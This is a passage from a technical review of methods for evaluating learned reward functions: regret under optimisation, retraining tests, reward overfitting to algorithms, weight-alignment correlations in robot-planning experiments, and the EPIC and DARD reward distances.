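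In another test, two sensors agreed on every terrain type in training but disagreed about lava. Rewards based on either sensor had therefore looked equally good. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour in the same environment

A learned reward can fail even if the environment stays the same, because optimising it leads the agent to behaviour that the training data did not contain. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studies this in three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

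Tien and colleagues generated trajectories by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy, and labelled pairs of them using the true reward. A neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. That is exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, so the behaviour was presumably much less varied than one would expect from the number of comparisons. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three runs.

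| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Learned reward collected (policy from learned / true reward) | True reward collected (policy from learned / true reward) | Success rate (policy from learned / true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | .966 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | .10 / .83 |
| Feeding | .976 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | .60 / .99 |
| Scratching | .928 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | .01 / .97 |

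In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward collected more learned reward but much less true reward than the other policy. Poor optimisation can't explain the failure, because the algorithm found behaviour that scored highly on the reward it was given.

In the feeding task, almost all training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. There, the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth is nearly equal to the distance between them, so a reward for reducing either one ranks the trajectories correctly. But the distance is smallest at the mouth, while the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past it. The learned reward followed the signed difference, so it was higher behind the patient's head than at the mouth. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and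 spun.

Removing features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance in the reaching task. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the robot needed the misleading feature. In the scratching task, more data and larger networks made little difference, but adding a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch greatly improved performance.

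Two of the four kinds of noise in the answers also made the policies do far worse without lowering test accuracy. One set of models with a validation accuracy of .995 produced worse behaviour than models with an accuracy of .985 that had learned from less data.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a sufficiently low expected test error does guarantee low regret. But for any fixed level of error, they also prove that realistic data distributions exist under which regret can still be high. A simple bound, worked out here, shows how both can be true. Let e be the average absolute error of the learned reward over the data, and suppose every action in every state makes up at least a share d of the data. A policy that always visits the worst-predicted state and action then has an average error of at most e/d per step, so

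$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2e}{d(1-\gamma)}$$

The factor of 2 allows for errors about both the best policy and the chosen one. With γ = .9 and d = .001, an average error of .01 gives a limit of 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10, so this limit is useless. Bringing it down to 1 requires an average error of .00005. An error of 10 in a situation that makes up a thousandth of the data raises the average by only .01, but a policy may lead to that situation much more often.

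Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy close to the training data by penalizing unfamiliar behaviour, using a second network to estimate how unfamiliar it was. Performance got even worse, because the agent could now exploit errors in the second network too. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist under the kinds of policy regularization that developers commonly use when training language models on human feedback.

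### Training a new policy on the finished reward

Many systems train the reward model and the policy together. The agent produces trajectories, a person compares some of them, the reward model learns from these comparisons, the agent trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. Researchers usually report how much true reward this agent collects. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) object that the agent may behave well even if the final reward function could not have taught that behaviour. To test this, they freeze the reward function, train a new agent on it from a random start, and measure the new agent's true reward.

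They ran this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with simulated answers to 2,000 comparisons. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, for totals of up to 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. Training the original agents for longer improved their performance, but new agents trained on the resulting reward functions did worse. The usual evaluation would therefore have favoured the reward functions that were worse for training new agents.

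McKinney and colleagues suspect the data is the cause. With 8 million steps, most of the compared fragments came from behaviour that already earned high reward, whereas with 1 million they covered the range from bad to good more evenly. A new agent starts with bad behaviour, so it needs a reward that distinguishes bad behaviour from slightly better behaviour. Their experiment does not isolate this cause, and in a small grid world, training the original agent for longer had no comparable effect.

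Another grid world had an inner and an outer room, with most of the reward in the inner one. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the data covered little of the outer room, and a single network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and got almost no reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging barely changed how the original agents performed, so measuring only their reward would not have revealed the improvement.

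### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

The metrics so far assumed a planner that returns the best trajectory for any weights. A learning algorithm may fall short of this, and its shortcomings then affect the measured regret. Let J(π) be the true return of policy π, and A(R) the policy that algorithm A learns from reward R. With R\* as the true reward and R′ as the learned one, the regret splits into two parts:

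$$J(\pi^*) - J(A(R')) = \big[J(\pi^*) - J(A(R^*))\big] + \big[J(A(R^*)) - J(A(R'))\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss the algorithm would incur even with the true reward. The second is the change in loss from using the learned reward instead. In the reaching task of Tien and colleagues, no policy can earn more than 0, so the first bracket is at most 5.6. The second is about 37, so most of the loss in that task comes from using the learned reward.

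The second part still depends on the algorithm, and it can be negative, because a wrong reward may be easier to learn from than the true one. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of algorithm matters for hand-written rewards in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They call a reward function overfitted if it beats an alternative with a particular algorithm and settings but loses to it on average across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

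Booth and colleagues tested reward functions in a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. For each of 5,196 such functions, they trained ten agents per setting with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action.

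Booth and colleagues found that an agent trained with one reward function stayed fed for an average of about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of .8, but for only about 6 with .99. They also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by experts. With one of these functions, the agent was fed for about 46 steps per episode using DDQN and almost none using A2C. They had picked this function because the gap was so large. The gap persisted in 30 further runs but was smaller, with averages of about 28 and 3.

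The rankings of the reward functions also hardly agreed. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were between .04 and .12 when the discount factor or learning rate changed, and between −.08 and .25 when the algorithm changed. For DDQN and Q-learning, the true reward function did not score best.

The quality of the final policies probably depends less on the algorithm than these correlations suggest. Booth and colleagues added up the true score over all of training, so a reward that takes a long time to produce a good policy gets a low score. Averages over ten agents are also noisy, which weakens any correlation. And changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, so it changes the task as well as the learner.

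Thirty people with experience in reinforcement learning were also asked to design a reward for this task. Of the 22 whose attempts qualified for the analysis, 15 had overfitted by a looser definition, which required an earlier attempt to beat the final one by at least 20,000 points with any of three algorithms. That margin equals only 4 steps per episode, and with ten runs per reward, some of these differences may be due to chance.

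In the same study, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards had the right optimal policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave .5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. With this reward, fetching food is worthwhile when it is near, but when it is far away the agent gets more reward by staying at the water and never eating.

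### Testing in more than one instance

Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend measuring reward in several test instances, as is common in machine learning. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of instances. If an estimate fails in a share p of all instances, it passes all of n randomly chosen ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Five passes therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 45 per cent at the usual 5 per cent level, and ruling out a failure rate of 5 per cent takes 59 passes. If all the sampled kitchens are free of lava, even a large number of passes does not show how the estimate performs in kitchens with lava.

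They also suggest choosing the test instances adversarially, by searching for those in which the estimate does worst. Unlike random tests, this could yield a bound that holds for every instance the search covers. If each of B's features in the earlier test between A and B can take any value up to 3, the worst case for the estimate (.4, .6) is B = (−2, 3), which ties with A under the learned weights and is worth .5 to the user. So the relative reward cannot fall below .5 in any test of this form. The guarantee requires a complete search and, like regret itself, requires knowing the true weights.

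Wilde and Alonso-Mora also suggest modifying the estimate after learning. Among all weights that collect as much reward in training as the original estimate, the robot would use those that do best in the test instance under the worst plausible preferences. In the example, every positive weight vector meets the training condition. If the weights sum to 1, A is worth 1 to any user, while B could be worth close to −5, so the robot would choose A. This is right for the user with weights (.5, .5), but a user with weights (.1, .9) would get about 3 units less reward than from B. They leave both ideas to future work.

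Retraining checks for a different problem, since it can reveal a bad reward even in the original environment. Repeating it with a second algorithm would also show whether the result depends on the first. But each repetition requires a full training run, which takes a lot of compute for large systems.

### When a learned reward provably transfers

Tests can cover only a sample of new environments. Guarantees also exist for environments where the states and actions stay the same but the actions have different effects. The main obstacle is potential shaping, which is harmless in the environment where the reward was learned but can be harmful in others.

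Suppose a robot can choose action a, which leads to room X, or action b, which leads to room Y, and the task ends when it leaves the room. The user's reward is 1 for action a and 0 otherwise. Suppose the learned reward differs from the user's only by a potential of −10 at X. With γ = .9, this changes the reward for a to 1 − 9 = −8 and adds 10 for leaving X, so choosing a still earns −8 + .9 × 10 = 1 in total, and choosing b still earns 0. Now suppose the layout changes so that a leads to Y and b leads to X. The user still wants a, but under the same learned reward, a earns −8 in total and b earns 9.

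Observing experts who share the same reward in two environments can make the learned reward transferable, because a change to the reward that doesn't affect the experts' policy in one environment often does in the other. If adding a constant is the only change that affects neither policy, and both policies are fully known, the learned reward transfers to any dynamics. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that this condition on the environments is not enough when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations.

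Their counterexample has two states, and the experts' reward is 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. Actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and a slight effect in the other, so the condition holds. But both experts act almost at random, and the opposite of the true reward explains their behaviour almost as well. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the second state, a policy trained on the opposite reward tends to leave it.

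What matters is how different the two environments are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat the shaping changes possible in each environment as a flat subspace of all reward tables and measure the angles between the two subspaces. The smallest angle is always 0, because constants belong to both, so the second smallest, θ₂, is the relevant one. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new dynamics is at most

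$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta \, \sigma \, \sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Reducing θ₂ from 90 to 10 degrees makes this limit about 66 times larger. They also prove that a reward from a single expert transfers approximately to environments that are similar enough to the original.

The guarantees apply to experts who choose somewhat randomly, as they do under entropy regularization. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar results to be difficult to obtain for experts who always take the best action. The constants are also very large. With γ = 0.9, four actions, rewards of up to 1 and a regularization strength of 1, two of the factors in their explicit formula already multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. The formula therefore gives no usable limit for a realistic number of demonstrations, although Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out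 that it describes the worst case.

Their experiments support the idea that the angle affects transfer. Two experts each moved through a windy grid world, with the wind blowing along the north-south axis for one and the east-west axis for the other. The learner received between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations from each expert. When stronger wind made the two environments more different, the learned rewards transferred better, both to a grid with wind in a new direction and to a windless one in which the actions had switched directions.

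## How well the metrics tracked performance in robot-planning experiments

The two theorems concern planning instances chosen to make a metric fail. To test the metrics on ordinary instances, Wilde and Alonso-Mora randomly generated users and instances for three robot tasks.

| Task | Number of features | What the features describe |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 3 | path length, jerk, closeness to people |
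| Driving simulator | 4 | speed, closeness to another vehicle, position in the lane, orientation on the road |
| Arm serving drinks | 8 | which drink the robot serves and how it moves past a plate and a stove |

The serving trajectories come from a set of 120 that Wilde and colleagues built for a real Fetch robot in their study of slider answers.

For each run, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 weight vectors, with each weight uniformly random between 0 and 1. They picked the users from this set and, without running a learning algorithm, treated all 100 vectors as estimates of each user's weights. For every user and instance, they calculated the correlation between the estimates' alignment and their relative reward. They repeated this with 40 random seeds, giving 1,000 user-instance pairs in total.

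### Alignment and relative reward

The experiments used Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which uses only the ranks. Spearman's therefore equals 1 whenever higher alignment always means higher reward, even if the relationship is curved.

| Task | Coefficient | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Lowest / highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
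| Dubins | Pearson | .41 | .43 | .28 | −.30 / .96 |
| Dubins | Spearman | .50 | .56 | .29 | −.36 / .97 |
| Driving | Pearson | .45 | .50 | .32 | −.39 / .96 |
| Driving | Spearman | .56 | .59 | .23 | −.17 / .97 |
| Serving | Pearson | .45 | .46 | .18 | −.06 / .87 |
| Serving | Spearman | .42 | .42 | .18 | −.06 / .85 |

With a Pearson coefficient of .45, a straight line accounts for about a fifth of the variation in relative reward. If the scatter is roughly bell-shaped and has no ties, the Spearman means imply that the better-aligned of two random estimates also yields more reward in 64 to 70 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The same figures hold for regret, because relative reward and regret rank the estimates identically for a given user and instance.

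The averages hide large differences between users and instances. For some, alignment ranked the estimates almost perfectly, while for others the better-aligned estimates tended to do worse. A developer who sees only the alignment can't tell which case applies. Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that alignment is not a reliable indicator of how much reward an estimate collects, and their figures support this at the level of a single user and instance.

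### Four patterns in the plots

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also plotted alignment against relative reward for five users in five instances of the Dubins and driving tasks. They say there are five patterns but list only four.

| Pattern | Relation between alignment and relative reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately linear | reward rises steadily with alignment | driving, users 2 and 4 in four of five instances |
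| Underestimate | most estimates with alignment above .5 are close to optimal | driving, users 3 and 5 in four of five instances |
| Overestimate | reward stays low until alignment is high, then rises steeply | Dubins, user 4 in three instances |
| Unstructured | little or no relation | various instances |

Alignment overestimated performance most strikingly for one Dubins user, for whom estimates with an alignment of about .95 had a relative reward below .25 in two instances. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call these solutions highly suboptimal, but the plots normalise relative reward and the captions don't give the formula. If each plot runs from the worst estimate to the best, .25 is only a quarter of the way between them. In an instance where the worst estimate has a relative reward of .8 and the best has 1, a plotted .25 would be an actual value of .85.

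An actual value below .25 is also possible at this alignment. For example, the true weights (.9, .05) and the estimate (.9, .35) have an alignment of .95, but the bound from the ratios of the weights allows a relative reward as low as .14. Without the original values, it's unclear how much this user lost. Rescaling each plot from worst to best would not change either correlation coefficient.

In an underestimate or an overestimate, alignment can still put the estimates in the right order, so a developer would misjudge the size of the loss but keep the right estimate. In an unstructured instance, alignment doesn't help the developer judge the loss or choose an estimate. Wilde and Alonso-Mora do not report how many of the 1,000 pairs fit each pattern, so the share of instances where alignment is useless is unknown.

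Correlations can also be low when alignment perfectly separates good estimates from bad ones, if nearly all the estimates are good. Suppose 95 of 100 estimates lead to the best trajectory, and the other 5, which lose a little reward, have the lowest alignment. If the alignments have a bell-shaped distribution, the Pearson coefficient is only about .47 and the Spearman coefficient about .38, because most of the variation in alignment makes no difference to the reward. These values are close to the reported averages, so some of the weak correlations may come from easy instances, where almost any estimate leads to the best trajectory.

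### Random estimates and learned ones

Researchers who report alignment usually want to know whether an algorithm has come close to the true weights. Random estimates seldom do. With weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the product of two independent weights averages 1/4 and the square of a weight averages 1/3, so for n features

$$\alpha \approx \frac{n/4}{n/3} = .75$$

With more features, alignments cluster more tightly around this value. The shares below are approximate and were calculated from the sampling rule, excluding the user's own weights.

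| Features | Estimates with alignment above .95 | Estimates with alignment above .98 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 8% |
| 4 | 11% | 3% |
| 8 | 2% | .1% |

In most serving runs, a user would have had no estimate above .98 except the true weights. The correlations for this task therefore contain almost no information about nearly correct estimates.

The clustering can also lower the correlation. The standard deviation of the alignments is about .18 with three features and .11 with eight. A relation with a Pearson coefficient of .6 at the wider spread would have a coefficient of only .42 at the narrower one, given the same slope and scatter around the line. So the serving task's modest correlations do not necessarily mean that alignment matters less there than in the other tasks.

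However, actual learning algorithms also often stop far short of an alignment of 1. Wilde and colleagues ran theirs on a harder version of the driving task, with ten features and 20 questions per user. The simulated user either used a slider or chose one trajectory, with the option of calling the trajectories about equal.

| How the robot chose questions | Type of answer | Final alignment | Final relative reward |
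|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | choice | .77 | .97 |
| Information gain | slider | .86 | 1 |
| Maximum regret | choice | .67 | .97 |
| Maximum regret | slider | .76 | 1 |
| Random | choice | .64 | .94 |
| Random | slider | .75 | .97 |

After 20 questions, average alignment was still between .64 and .86, so it is reasonable to study estimates in this range. But the robot had lost at most 6 per cent of the achievable reward, so alignment, as an absolute measure, greatly underestimated how well the robot would drive.

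In the table, information gain with choices had a slightly higher alignment than maximum regret with sliders (.77 against .76) but a lower relative reward (.97 against 1). The direction of the remaining error probably explains this, because maximum regret tends to leave errors in weights that hardly affect the path. Random estimates have no such tendency, so a learned estimate can do better than a random one with the same alignment. It can also do worse if its errors lie in directions that the questions barely covered and that the planner then exploits.

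The correlations from random estimates don't carry over directly to learned ones. A closer test would run several learning algorithms, save their estimates after each question, and report the correlation separately for estimates above .9 or .95. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's design can't provide this, but its results don't depend on any particular algorithm.

### Comparing averages instead of individual estimates

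Papers on reward learning usually compare averages over many simulated users, and alignment predicts which algorithm collects more reward more reliably for these averages than for a single user. If the correlation between alignment and relative reward is .45, and one algorithm's alignment is half a standard deviation higher than another's, the better-aligned algorithm has about a 57 per cent chance of also collecting more reward for a single user. For the average over 100 independent users, the chance is about 96 per cent.

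This calculation assumes that the two algorithms make the same kinds of errors, only of different sizes. If one of them systematically avoids errors that lose a lot of reward, as maximum regret does, adding users does not remove the discrepancy. In the ten-feature driving task, the reversal remains even though each average covers 284 runs. For each method of choosing questions, however, sliders improved both metrics, so alignment ranked the two types of answer correctly.

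### Training reward and test reward

Wilde and Alonso-Mora then tested how well reward in one instance predicts reward in another. They fixed a training instance, calculated the relative reward of all 100 estimates there, and correlated it with their relative reward in test instances, again with 40 seeds.

| Task | Coefficient | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Lowest / highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
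| Dubins | Pearson | .44 | .47 | .23 | −.50 / .97 |
| Dubins | Spearman | .45 | .43 | .26 | −.55 / .97 |
| Driving | Pearson | .48 | .47 | .25 | −.57 / .90 |
| Driving | Spearman | .76 | .83 | .19 | −.07 / .95 |
| Serving | Pearson | .80 | .91 | .26 | −.21 / 1.00 |
| Serving | Spearman | .80 | .93 | .28 | −.17 / 1.00 |

The paper describes the correlations as weak for both the Dubins and the driving task. For driving, that description fits the Pearson coefficient but not the Spearman coefficient, which has a mean of .76 and a median of .83. Under the same assumptions as before, a Spearman coefficient of .76 means that the better of two estimates in training is also better in the test about 78 per cent of the time. The size of the loss carried over from training to test less well than the ranking did. In two of the five plotted driving instances, almost every estimate was close to optimal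 for four of the five users, so a large loss in training could become a negligible one in the test.

Both means for the driving task are lower than the .92 that the 2020 maximum-regret study found for a similar task, perhaps because the randomly generated instances here varied more.

The serving task is a partial exception to the claim that training reward transfers poorly. Its medians are above .9, and the means are lower because training reward was a poor predictor for a minority of users and instances. The main text does not explain how Wilde and Alonso-Mora made several instances from the serving data. If the instances shared many of the 120 trajectories, a strong correlation would be unsurprising, and would be weak evidence that training reward predicts performance when the robot moves to a different kitchen.

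The two sets of correlations can also be compared, though Wilde and Alonso-Mora do not do this. Alignment is the same in every instance, so its correlation with relative reward indicates how well it would predict reward in a new instance.

| Task | Spearman mean, alignment with reward | Spearman mean, training reward with test reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins | .50 | .45 |
| Driving | .56 | .76 |
| Serving | .42 | .80 |

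Training reward predicted performance better than alignment did in two tasks and slightly worse in the Dubins task. A researcher who has the true weights and a planner would therefore usually learn more from testing an estimate in a single instance than from calculating its alignment, at least when the estimates are as varied as these. Averaging over several training instances should help further by reducing the influence of any unusual one.

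### Limits and later measurements

Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge as limitations that their planning problems are simple and that they did not study how common these failures are in published work. They also suggest that changing the features might make both metrics more reliable, but they do not know whether a general method for this exists or whether each instance would need its own substitute features.

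As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of these experiments. Ellis and colleagues state that simple comparisons of parameters correlate poorly with differences in how reward functions behave, but they cite earlier work for this rather than measuring it. McKinney and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer, in which new agents are trained on a finished reward. Mirenzi and Admoni report both metrics but not the correlation between them.

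In the closest later evidence, Dennler and colleagues found that average alignment and average regret agreed in all eight of their settings. Four settings used random weights with 4, 8, 16 or 32 features. Across the twelve averages from three algorithms, lower alignment always came with higher regret, partly because adding features made both metrics worse. Close agreement was also to be expected because the trajectories' features were limited to a ball, the shape for which alignment determines regret exactly.

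One of the published average regrets is 2.115, but regret cannot exceed 2 in this set-up, where the features and the true weights both lie in a ball of radius 1. The scale of at least one of these quantities must therefore differ from the description.

The other four settings are a more demanding test because the robot had to choose from previously collected trajectories, which form a set with corners. But the paper gives two sets of figures for the voice task. In the main results, CMA-ES does better than CMA-ES-IG on both metrics. In the appendix, CMA-ES-IG is slightly ahead, with alignments of about .93 and .92 and almost equal regrets. Both metrics give the same order within each set, but a small difference in alignment went with a large difference in regret only in the main results.

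## Distances between whole reward functions

Regret depends on the algorithm that trains the policy, and it covers only the environments tested. Comparing parameters avoids both problems but also counts differences that don't affect behaviour. Researchers designed reward distances to avoid all three problems. They compare two whole reward functions without training a policy, and they are 0 when the functions differ only in ways that don't affect behaviour.

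In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) use an example with three outcomes to show why reward functions need to be compared directly. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. In training the agent goes to A, so its behaviour looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. Comparing the two reward functions beforehand would reveal that the agent ranks B and C in the wrong order.

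### Why Euclidean distance fails

A reward function for a process with finitely many states is a list of numbers, one for each transition (a state, an action and the next state). The Euclidean distance between two such lists is the square root of the summed squared differences. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this distance can be large even when the two reward functions rank policies identically, and small even when they rank them in opposite orders.

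Multiplying a reward function by a large number can make its Euclidean distance from the original arbitrarily large without changing behaviour. For example, if a user's rewards for two actions are (1, 0), learned rewards of (100, 0) are 99 away but always lead to the right action. Shrinking two opposite reward functions makes the distance between them arbitrarily small, even though they still lead to different actions. If the user's rewards are (.01, 0) and the learned ones are (0, .01), they are only .014 apart, but the learned rewards always lead to the wrong action.

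The angle between the lists does not depend on their scale, but potential shaping can change it. In the bicycle example, shaping changed every policy's return by the same amount, yet the alignment between the two reward tables was −.93. A useful distance therefore has to remove shaping before it measures an angle.

### EPIC

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, is the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose. It first converts each reward to a canonical form:

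$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The researcher chooses a distribution over states and one over actions. S and S′ are independent draws from the first, and A is a draw from the second. The mean of R(s, A, S′) is the average reward for leaving state s. Shaping subtracts the potential Φ(s) from the reward for every transition out of s, which lowers this average by Φ(s), apart from a constant. Subtracting the average therefore cancels Φ(s). The term with s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term cancels the constants.

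EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 when the rewards are perfectly correlated, .71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites. If the coverage distribution uses the same independent draws as the first step, the canonical rewards average 0 and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. EPIC is then close to weight alignment, applied to reward tables with shaping removed. A cosine of .98 corresponds to a distance of .10.

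In an invented example, an agent can stay in its current room or switch to the other of two rooms at every step. The user's reward is 1 for every step that ends in room Y. The second reward adds shaping to the user's reward, with a potential of −10 at Y and γ = .9. The third rewards the agent for switching rooms. All averages weight both rooms equally.

| Move | User's reward | With shaping | Canonical form of both | Switching reward | Its canonical form |
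|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −.5 | 0 | −.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | −8 | .5 | 1 | .5 |
| Y to X | 0 | 10 | −.5 | 1 | .5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 2 | .5 | 0 | −.5 |

With shaping, the average reward is −4 for leaving X, 6 for leaving Y and 1 overall. The canonical reward for moving from X to Y is therefore −8 + .9 × 6 + 4 − .9 × 1 = .5. The raw rewards in the second and third columns have a correlation of −.62, but their EPIC distance is 0. The switching reward is uncorrelated with the user's, so their EPIC distance is .71.

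### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits regret. If π₁ is optimal for R₁ and π₂ for R₂, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_1 \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

where J₁ is the expected return under R₁. K measures coverage. At every time step, the probability that either optimal policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's probability in the coverage distribution. If the distribution leaves out a transition that one of the policies makes, no finite K exists and the guarantee disappears. With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

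The theorem holds for any dynamics, so a small distance limits the loss even in environments where nobody has tested the reward. But the limit can be very loose. In the two-room example, K is 4, the size of the user's reward is 1.41, and the limit for the switching reward is 640. The agent that switches rooms at every step loses about 5, and the best policy earns only 10. The limit falls below 10 only if the distance is below .011, which corresponds to a cosine of .9998.

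### Tests of EPIC

Gleave and colleagues first compared hand-written rewards. Two rewards for a small grid had the same optimal policy when every move succeeded, but different ones when the agent could slip towards a cliff. The EPIC distance between them was .27, but comparing policies trained in the grid without slipping would have made them look equivalent. In a task where a point moves along a line, EPIC gave equivalent rewards a distance below .001. A distance based on the correlation between episode returns was .56 for one such pair, because the episodes started in different states. A third method, which searches for the closest equivalent reward, gave .58 and took 31 hours, compared with 17 seconds for a rough EPIC estimate.

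They then tested learned rewards in a maze where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. One reward came from regression on the true reward values, one from comparisons and two from AIRL, a method that trains a reward and a policy together from expert demonstrations. The coverage distribution came from random actions, an expert or a mixture of the two. For each reward, they trained nine new agents in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

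| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward (random / expert / mixed) | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | < .001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | .036 / .034 / .026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | .069 / .100 / .057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | .572 / .520 / .404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | .776 / .930 / .894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
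| Mirage | .017 / < .001 / .397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, including in the maze with the moved wall. The experiment covered only four learned rewards in two distinct groups, so it gives little evidence of how well EPIC ranks rewards within each group. After the wall moved, agents trained on the comparison reward did better than those trained on the true reward.

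The policies AIRL trained together with its rewards returned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, as good as the policy from the true reward, and only new agents trained on those rewards failed. McKinney and colleagues later found a similar gap when they retrained agents on finished rewards, but the EPIC distances indicated the problem without retraining.

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random agents rarely reach this spot and experts have no reason to go there, so under either kind of coverage, Mirage's measured distance from the true reward was smaller than any learned reward's. The mixture revealed the difference because its agents often got past the wall and then strayed. Gleave and colleagues note that any method that only samples a reward's values, including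 training a policy on it, has predictive power only for the transitions it visits. A developer who doesn't know where the errors are can't check that the coverage distribution includes them.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's canonical form requires rewards for moves between all pairs of states, including impossible ones. Suppose a robot in a corridor with 100 positions can step left, stay or step right. To canonicalise the reward for stepping from 50 to 51, EPIC also needs the reward for jumping from 50 to 90. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a move that is impossible now may be possible in another environment. But a learned reward's training data contain no such jumps, so its values for them can be arbitrary.

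Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, keeps the correlation step and changes the canonical form:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

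Here S′ is a state that the robot could reach from s, and S″ is one that it could reach from s′. For the move from 50 to 51 in the corridor, these states are positions 49 to 52. The last term still pairs states that needn't be adjacent, such as 49 and 52, but a jump of three positions is much closer to the training data than a jump of 40.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm must touch a target. In each simulation, one reward function gave the correct reward plus shaping for possible transitions but random noise for impossible ones. The distances below use coverage from random actions, and all results are averages over five runs.

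| Environment | Reward | DARD | EPIC | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | true reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls | noise on impossible transitions | 0 | .642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | regression | .028 | .690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | comparisons | .110 | .697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | true reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | noise on impossible transitions | 0 | .529 | 83.4 |
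| Reacher | regression | .050 | .182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | comparisons | .064 | .165 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC placed the reward learned from comparisons closer to the true reward than the one learned by regression, although the policy trained on the comparison reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but its distances differ far less than the policies' returns. Bouncing Balls is a less neutral test because Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the reward network an input, the squared distance between successive states, that takes extreme values on impossible transitions.

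DARD distances can be compared only when they are computed under the same coverage. With expert coverage, the regression reward in Reacher had a DARD distance of .184, nearly three times the comparison reward's distance under random coverage. Most distances changed little when a learned transition model replaced the exact one. DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, for example when a robot moves in tiny time steps and its reward is the distance to a goal. Noise in the learned reward can then outweigh the real differences.

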